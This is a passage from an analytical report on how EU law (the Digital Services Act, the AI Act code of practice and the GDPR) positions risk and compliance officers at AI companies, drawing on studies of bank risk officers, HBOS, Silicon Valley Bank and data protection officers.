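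The presumption should matter much less for the most severe risks, because the DSA covers only harm that stems from the service. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent or might escape its developer's control depends mainly on the model, whichever service it runs in. OpenAI also sells other businesses access to its models, and those uses are not part of ChatGPT search, so Recital 118 gives no reason to skip the AI Act's duties for them.

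The exception is partly circular, since a company has to look for a risk before it can identify one. An executive could argue that the DSA assessment is complete, that nobody has found any other risk, and that the hacking tests are therefore unnecessary. The AI risk officer could rightly reply that the code of practice requires signatories to consider cyberattacks in any case, and that a recital cannot cancel a duty in a law's articles.

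The presumption works in only one direction. Nothing in the recital suggests that following the code satisfies the DSA, and a strong AI risk officer cannot replace the compliance function the DSA requires. The law firm Burges Salmon warns in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act.

### Could one person hold both posts?

No rule expressly forbids one officer from holding both the DSA and AI roles, and combining them has practical advantages. The officer would see the whole risk, from the model's raw abilities to its effect on a 15-year-old user, and executives could not play two officers off against each other. The officer would also have some of the DSA's protection in the AI role, because the company could not remove them as head of compliance without the management body's approval. But it could still take away the AI role and leave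 them as head of compliance.

The two job descriptions do not fit together well, however. At a company that follows the code's model arrangement, someone who held both posts would sit on the management body they report to under the DSA, and would check assessments they had helped carry out.

Another obstacle is that the two roles may be at different companies. If the DSA provider is the Irish company and the models come from California, a shared officer would answer to two boards in two countries. The roles also require very different knowledge, and few people are expert in both EU platform law and biological weapons.

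For a company of OpenAI's size, two officers seem better than one, provided that each has a right to see the other's assessments and they can take a joint objection to the parent company's board. A small developer with one designated service might reasonably give both posts to one person and rely on outside specialists for the dangerous-capability tests. That officer would have an even greater need for direct access to the non-executive directors, because nobody else in the company would be checking the same decision.

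### A new model for ChatGPT search

A hypothetical case shows how the laws differ. In March 2027, a company structured like OpenAI plans to put a new model into its chatbot's search feature within ten days. The head of compliance, in Dublin, objects because in early results the model gives teenagers detailed advice on extreme dieting. The AI risk officer, in San Francisco, also objects, believing that the tests of the model's hacking abilities are incomplete.

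| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and code of practice | Due diligence directive, from July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear the objection | The management body, if the head of compliance decides to warn it | Nobody in particular, though the officer sits among the executives | Nobody |
| Who decides | The company; directors must take an active part in risk decisions but need not approve the launch | The company, which must first find the systemic risks acceptable | The company |
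| What the company records | The risk assessment and, for at least three years, its supporting documents | A Model Report with its reasons for going ahead and how it decided | Evidence of due diligence, for at least five years |
| What the regulator sees | The assessment's results, the yearly audit and, on request, the supporting documents | The Model Report, normally by the time of release, and more on request | What it asks for, or what somebody reports to it |

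The due diligence directive would add little even in 2029, because it is doubtful whether it covers harm from using a model. The ten days before the launch might go as follows.

1. The head of compliance asks for the risk assessment that Article 34 requires before critical features launch. The product team replies that a new model is only an update. The Commission's 2025 report stresses the importance of assessments before new functions launch, so the head has a good argument, but the company makes the first judgement.

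2. The head of compliance writes to the Irish board and, to be safe, to the parent's safety committee. The AI risk officer raises the hacking tests with the other executives but has no right under the code to take the matter to the non-executives. If the two officers have talked, the head's letter can mention both objections. Otherwise, the directors may hear only about dieting.

3. The executives look for a compromise. They could put the model into ordinary chat first and keep it out of search, or launch it everywhere except the EU. Either would weaken the head of compliance's legal position, but neither answers the AI risk officer, because the code's test of acceptable risk applies to the model wherever the company uses it.

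4. The chief executive decides to launch on time. The Irish board can refuse to offer the model in the EU, if it is willing to defy its parent. The parent's safety committee can delay the release for everyone if the company has given it the power that OpenAI's committee announced in 2024. No EU law requires either body to vote.

5. The company sends the AI Office its Model Report, which might not mention the AI risk officer's objection. The head of compliance's letter is in the file behind the DSA assessment, where the Commission will find it only if it asks.

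The Commission supervises the company under both laws, so its staff could compare the two sets of documents. They might notice, for instance, that the company told one team that the model was a minor update and the other that it was much more capable than the last one. The proposal behind the AI Act's 2026 amendments included AI Office oversight of many AI systems built into designated services, which would make this comparison easier. But staff would still have to think to compare the documents, and by then the model would probably have been in use for months.

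A cautious company could avoid most of this by requiring one release file with both officers' written opinions and sending it to both boards before launch. This would add little work, because the two officers have to write their assessments anyway.

### The maximum fines

For a company with €40 billion in worldwide annual turnover, the highest possible fines are as follows.

| Law | Ceiling | Calculation | Maximum fine |
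|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 74 | 6% of worldwide turnover | €40 billion × 0.06 | €2.4 billion |
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €40 billion × 0.03 | €1.2 billion |
| Due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover | €40 billion × 0.03 | €1.2 billion |

The three fines add up to €4.8 billion, or 12% of turnover, but no company is likely to pay that much. AliExpress's €550 million was the largest DSA fine up to early December 2026. The Court of Justice also allows authorities to punish the same conduct under two laws only on certain conditions, including that the authorities coordinate and the total stays proportionate. In the example, though, a poor assessment of the risks to teenagers and an unfinished hacking test are different failures, so each could lead to a fine.

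Because the DSA's maximum fine is higher, the head of compliance has a stronger financial argument than the AI risk officer, even when the AI risk is far worse. For giving the regulator incorrect information, however, the AI Act has the higher maximum, which is still 3% of turnover, compared with 1% under the DSA, or €400 million for this company. Under the DSA, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to comply, or about €5.5 million a day in this case.

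All these figures assume that fines are based on the whole group's turnover. If the provider under the DSA were only an Irish subsidiary with, say, €8 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would fall from €2.4 billion to €480 million. The Commission therefore has a strong reason to treat the group as the provider, as it did with X. If a company disputes this over a fine and loses, it will find it harder to argue that its head of compliance needs to report only to the Irish subsidiary's board.

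## What do banking and data protection show about the authority of such officers?

Banking and data protection have had such officers for longer than the AI industry has. Many large American banks had a chief risk officer by the late 1990s, and since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Appointing a risk officer seems to have done little by itself to reduce risk at banks, though some evidence suggests that officers with high rank or direct access to the board did better. Data protection officers have unusually strong protection against dismissal, but their job is mainly to advise.

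### Do banks with powerful risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. Only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all did by 2008.

The study scores each bank's risk management on an index with six components. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average.

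The main outcome is "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. Banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between banks, went with tail risk 5.4% lower in the simplest comparison and 13.2% lower in a comparison of each bank with itself over time. The larger figure would reduce the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful but modest reduction.

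Banks with strong risk management in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also held fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

The index measures an officer's standing more than their formal powers. It doesn't record who could dismiss the officer or whether the officer could stop a trade. Pay is still a reasonable sign of influence, and by that standard few risk officers had much influence, since they were among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations.

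### The reporting line

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more directly at whom the risk officer reports to. They compared 2006 data on 372 American banks with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, but could establish the reporting line for only 85 banks, mostly large ones.

Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line, depending on which other factors were controlled for. Returns were 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. These differences are large, but only seven banks were in the first group and six in the second, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The study also measures shareholder returns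 rather than safety, and it acknowledges that a strong risk officer may reduce returns in good years by refusing profitable risks.

Having the risk officer on a bank's executive board made no measurable difference to returns. This slightly weakens the case for the model arrangement in the AI Act's code of practice, which makes the person who monitors risk an executive but gives them no direct reporting line to the non-executives.

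Banks with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. In one of the study's estimates, having a committee was associated with higher returns overall only if it met more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times.

The few later findings on reporting lines support the same conclusion. A doctoral thesis by Lone found that banks with female risk officers took less risk when the officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Yet in a survey by the trade publication Bank Director, 81% of respondents said their risk officer reported directly to the chief executive, though some of those officers may also report to a board committee.

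### Riskier derivatives

A study of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, was much less favorable to risk officers. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest derivatives, but not of safer, traditional ones such as futures. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency.

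The abstract of *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) suggests two explanations. The first is that risk officers set out to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", which led them to favour the new derivatives. Pernell told the university that risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and responded by presenting themselves as able to increase profits.

The second explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have acted responsibly allow themselves to act less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had a senior risk officer, other managers may have felt less need to control their own risks. An AI company could have the same problem if researchers assume that a safety team will catch whatever they miss.

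This study and Ellul and Yerramilli's could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. A bank can hold many complex derivatives and still limit its losses on them, for instance by using some to offset others. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had larger derivatives trading operations. They also measured how important the risk officer was, while this study measured whether the bank had appointed one.

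### Why the correlations may mislead

A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a strong risk officer, so its losses would be low even if the officer had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli use the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to look for this problem. Banks that suffered badly in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years, and they did not strengthen it more than the others did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its lending and its choice of risk officer.

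The bias can also make risk officers appear to cause risk. A bank that plans to expand into complex derivatives has good reason to hire a risk officer first, which could explain part of what Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a change in culture. For example, a new chief executive might cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results, though they consider the effects of culture and of the risk officer's authority very difficult to separate.

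A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers avoids much of this problem, because reluctant banks have to appoint them too. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

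The researchers compared banks that had to create these posts with banks that already had them, before and after the change. For risk committees, they also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it. Neither method showed that the requirements reduced risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises the later version of the study, in which they ran 120 variations of the analysis. Having a risk committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the variations and significantly higher risk in 14%. The remaining 83% showed no significant effect.

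This bank study is the most relevant to EU law, because the Digital Services Act also imposes a compliance function on companies that might not have wanted one. However, too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second method to work for risk officers. The data run from 2005 to 2018, and American banks had no second crisis between 2010 and 2018 in which a good officer could have made a visible difference. The researchers also could not tell whether each officer reported to the risk committee, as the law required, so they tested only whether the bank had one.

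Balasubramanyan and colleagues consider their findings compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the post. That seems the most sensible reading of all four studies. A legal requirement to appoint an officer probably achieves little if the company can choose how much influence the officer has.

### HBOS

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, was formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. It failed on 1 October 2008, the day it first received emergency support, according to *The failure of HBOS plc*, a 2015 report by two UK regulators, the FCA and the PRA.

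HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of group regulatory risk, in late 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about excessive growth and an aggressive sales culture, and that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, had got rid of him for it. The bank denied this. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* notes that KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, had investigated and found that HBOS had not removed Moore for being "excessively robust".

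Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, had known of problems with the risk function since the end of 2002. In December 2004, shortly after Moore left, it found that group risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business, but it did not make the bank fix this. *The failure of HBOS plc* criticises the FSA's supervisory approach for trusting firms' senior managers and control functions too much and testing them too little. X's auditors took a similar risk when they accepted the company's documents as evidence of its compliance function's authority.

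In 2013 a parliamentary commission went further, finding that the heads of group risk lacked experience in the field, had lower status than the lending divisions, and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. Bright Law's *Case study* quotes the commission calling these weaknesses "a matter of design, not accident" and holding two successive chief executives and the chairman responsible.

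A risk officer who hopes to be promoted to run a lending division has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it now, even without any threat of dismissal. None of the EU rules on risk officers deals with this incentive.

In the newspaper article *HBOS collapse* (Moore, 2015), Moore treated the regulators' report as his vindication. But keeping him might not have saved the bank, because his job concerned regulatory matters such as how staff sold products to customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies, particularly in property. A rule requiring the non-executives to approve his dismissal might not have protected his job, because KPMG's findings would have given them a respectable reason to agree.

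### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, the problem was that the post of chief risk officer was vacant for months. In early 2022 the bank began talks with its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about her departure, and she stepped down on 29 April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). She stayed until October in an advisory role that included helping to find a successor. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that Kim Olson took over in December. The bank collapsed on 10 March 2023.

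The bank's eight months without a chief risk officer came at a particularly bad time. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose through 2022. A chief risk officer would have been the obvious person to object to two decisions described in the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Managers responded to warnings from the bank's interest-rate model by changing its assumptions so that the risk looked smaller, and they removed some of the bank's protection against rising rates.

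But the vacancy does not explain the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have a chief risk officer. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. That made it exceptionally active by the measure in Aebi and colleagues' study, which shows that the number of meetings is a poor guide to what happens in them.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors noticed many of its weaknesses but were slow to act on them, partly because the bank looked profitable until shortly before it failed. When it failed, customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

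EU rules on risk officers mostly protect the person who holds the post. They do not say how quickly a company must fill a vacancy or who may exercise the officer's powers in the meantime. An AI company that wants to avoid scrutiny for a while can therefore remove its officer with the necessary approval and delay appointing a successor.

### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in organisations whose main activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. A company that runs a popular chatbot in the EU will usually need one. The officer advises on the law, checks whether the organisation follows it and deals with the data protection authority.

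Article 38 sets out the officer's position. The table applies it to an AI company that wants to train its next model on users' conversations.

| Guarantee in Article 38 | What it means for the company |
|---|---|
| Proper and timely involvement in all data protection issues | The research team has to involve the officer while it is still choosing the data |
| Resources, and access to personal data and processing operations | The officer can examine the conversations and the system that collects them |
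| No instructions on how to do the job | The chief executive cannot tell the officer to find the plan lawful |
| No dismissal or penalty for doing the job | The company cannot cut the officer's bonus because of an objection |
| Direct reporting to the highest level of management | The officer can take the objection past the head of research |
| No conflict of interests | The officer cannot also be the person who decides which data to use |

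Some of these guarantees are stronger than the Digital Services Act's. Access to data and early involvement are in the binding text, and the ban on penalties covers a pay cut as well as dismissal. The officer may also consult the data protection authority on their own initiative, a point that the Digital Services Act leaves unclear for heads of compliance.

The officer has no veto, however. If the training is likely to create a high risk for users, the company must first assess that risk and seek the officer's advice, but it does not have to follow it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company that rejects the advice should record its reasons in writing. "The highest level of management" may also mean the executives, so the officer is not guaranteed access to the non-executive directors.

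### Two rulings on dismissal

The EU's Court of Justice has clarified the extent of the protection in two German cases. In the first, the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was reorganising and wanted to outsource the work. German law allows an employer to dismiss such an officer only for a serious reason, and a reorganisation does not normally count. Leistritz argued that this rule went further than the GDPR allowed.

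The court disagreed in June 2022. It held that the GDPR forbids dismissing officers for reasons connected with their tasks, and that a member state may protect them against other dismissals. But it also held that national law must not prevent a company from removing an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly. The German courts then treated the dismissal as invalid.

The ruling also shows how weak the EU's own protection is. In a country without Germany's extra rule, a company could give a reorganisation as the reason for the dismissal, and the officer would probably have to prove that this was a pretext. That could be hard to do, since a company can reorganise at almost any time.

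The second case, in February 2023, concerned X-FAB, a chip manufacturer in Dresden. Its data protection officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer because it considered the two roles incompatible. The Court of Justice held that a conflict of interests exists if an officer's other tasks involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. It left the national court to apply that test, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later accepted the removal.

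The X-FAB test would apply well to AI. Under that test, it would be hard to defend combining the top research and risk jobs, as Anthropic did in 2024, because a chief science officer has far more influence over a company's models than a works council chair has over its data.

Data protection authorities have also enforced the rule on conflicts of interest. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary whose officer was supposed to monitor companies that he managed. These fines are small for a large company, but the decisions give organisations a clearer idea of what independence means than heads of compliance under the Digital Services Act have yet been given.

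### What officers told the authorities

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities jointly investigated the position of data protection officers, largely by questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results in January 2024 as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. The Board found the results encouraging, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said they had the necessary skills, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently.

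The report also lists obstacles, including a lack of resources, conflicts of interest and officers who do not report to the highest level of management. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB* notes that many organisations had not properly defined the officer's role and that some gave the officer unrelated work. Several authorities were worried about outside officers who took on so many clients that they had too little time for each. An AI company that shares a few outside safety experts with its competitors could have the same problem.

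*Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) reports on a parallel survey by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority for the EU's own institutions, and found a high level of compliance with officers' advice. This result may not carry over to companies, because a company with a product to launch has more to gain from ignoring that advice than a public institution does.

Officers' own answers are useful evidence about their workload and training, but weaker evidence about their authority. An officer who answers a regulator's questions has some reason to avoid embarrassing their employer. An officer may also feel independent because the company never interferes, even if it never listens to their advice. It would have been better to ask how often the organisation changed a plan because of the officer's advice, and what happened when it rejected that advice.

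### Are such posts cosmetic?

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec gave the sceptical view its best-known name, "cosmetic compliance", in a 2003 article. She argued that American law reduced companies' liability if they had internal compliance structures, although there was little evidence that these structures prevented misconduct. Companies therefore had a reason to build the cheapest structures that would look convincing to a court. Lawyers and consultants sold compliance programmes, so they had little reason to point out that the programmes might not work.

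In the sociologist Lauren Edelman's account, vague laws leave employers to work out what compliance means, so employers create policies, offices and complaint procedures. Once most employers have these structures, judges begin to treat them as evidence of compliance. In a 2011 study of 1,024 American federal court opinions on workplace civil rights from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to the structures without examining whether they were adequate.

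Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021), based largely on interviews and observation at technology companies. He found privacy staff who cared about their work but whose employers steered it towards paperwork and reducing legal risk. Engineers designed products with little input from the privacy staff. The companies could let the privacy team write assessments while making the important decisions in other meetings, so they did not need to silence anyone.

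All three arguments apply uncomfortably well to the Digital Services Act, because its standard of "sufficient authority" is vague and auditors rely on documents. The Dodd-Frank study's findings are also what a sceptic would expect.

Vague legal standards, which Edelman sees as an invitation to pretend to comply, can also give an officer influence, provided that the company fears the consequences of getting it wrong. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that officers in Germany and the United States had more influence over business decisions than those in France, Spain and the UK. They attributed this partly to broad legal standards combined with the risk that regulators or the public would punish mistakes. Executives therefore needed somebody who could tell them what would cause trouble.

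Frank Dobbin, who co-wrote the critical study of bank risk officers, also published a study with Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly in 2006. It covered diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over about 30 years. Training and performance reviews did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for results worked better, and it made the other measures more effective.

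Interviews with privacy officers have a weakness, since people tend to describe their own jobs as important. Waldman's interviews included engineers and others, which makes his gloomier account somewhat more persuasive about product design. Neither side has shown that all compliance posts are alike. The sceptics are probably right about what happens when regulators check only that a post exists, but the reply suggests that the same post can become useful once somebody outside the company examines results and can impose a serious penalty.

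### Does independence cut officers off?

An officer who takes no part in the business is hard to corrupt but may be the last to hear about decisions, because colleagues tend to consult people who help them solve problems. If the data protection officer only ever comments on finished plans, a research team will learn to wait until its plans are finished before consulting the officer.

Involvement has its own danger. In Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's study, bank risk officers gained influence by promising to help make money, and may have come to see risk as the traders did. Risk officers have continued to become more involved since the bank failures of 2023. RMA's *CROs Report Faster-Moving Risks, Tougher Oversight* (2024), an industry survey, reports that many risk teams now play a greater role in setting strategy. This could mean that risk officers have finally gained a say in important decisions,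 or that they will find it harder to criticise a strategy they helped write.

HBOS had a version of both problems. Its risk staff had too little influence over the lending divisions, yet the most senior of them looked to the business for their next job. Having little part in business decisions therefore does not guarantee that risk staff will judge them independently.

Under the GDPR, the data protection officer must be involved early and see the data, but must not decide why and how the organisation uses it. This seems a better rule than keeping the officer away from the business. At an AI company, the risk officer could attend the meetings where researchers plan safety tests and say which tests are missing. Someone else would choose the release date, and the officer's bonus would not depend on meeting it.

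It is harder to keep the officer's oversight separate from business decisions if the officer also has to approve a model's release, because someone who can block a release will soon have to negotiate the conditions for approving it. Giving the officer that power may be justified for a dangerous model, but the company would then need somebody else, such as internal audit, to review the officer's decisions.

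### Which findings carry over to AI companies?

The bank studies measure losses to the bank and its shareholders. If an AI model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company's share price may barely move. Directors who would listen to a risk officer at a bank out of self-interest might therefore listen less at an AI company. Data protection officers are a closer comparison, because they mainly protect people outside the organisation. Outsiders would also find it harder to judge an AI risk officer's work than a bank risk officer's, because banks publish their bad loans every year, but a catastrophe that an officer prevented doesn't appear in any accounts.

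Reporting directly to the board helps an officer only if the directors can act against the chief executive's wishes. At a company whose founders control most of the votes, some directors may owe their seats to the person the officer is complaining about, so Aebi and colleagues' result, which is already fragile, may not apply. GDPR-style protection depends less on the board, since a court can overturn a dismissal even if every director approved it. That makes it attractive for founder-controlled companies, though a founder can still keep the officer and ignore the advice.

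Courts are too slow to influence the release of an AI model. The dismissed officer at Leistritz waited about four years for a final ruling, and an AI company might release a dozen major models in that time. Silicon Valley Bank went eight months without a chief risk officer, which would span at least two releases at the pace of recent years. A risk committee that meets every quarter, the minimum under the Dodd-Frank rules, might not meet at all between the first worrying test result and the launch. The committee would need to be able to meet at a few days' notice, and a named deputy would have to take over the officer's powers on the day the post becomes vacant.

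Few people understand the most capable models well enough to challenge those who build them, and most of them already work in research at an AI company. HBOS shows the danger of choosing risk officers who do not know the field. Officers chosen from the research staff pose a different risk, because they may share their former colleagues' confidence and want to return to research later. A company could reduce that risk by fixing the officer's term in advance and having the non-executives set the officer's pay. It could also bar the officer from moving straight into a job that depends on the people they monitored, although some of the few candidates would probably turn down the post on those terms.
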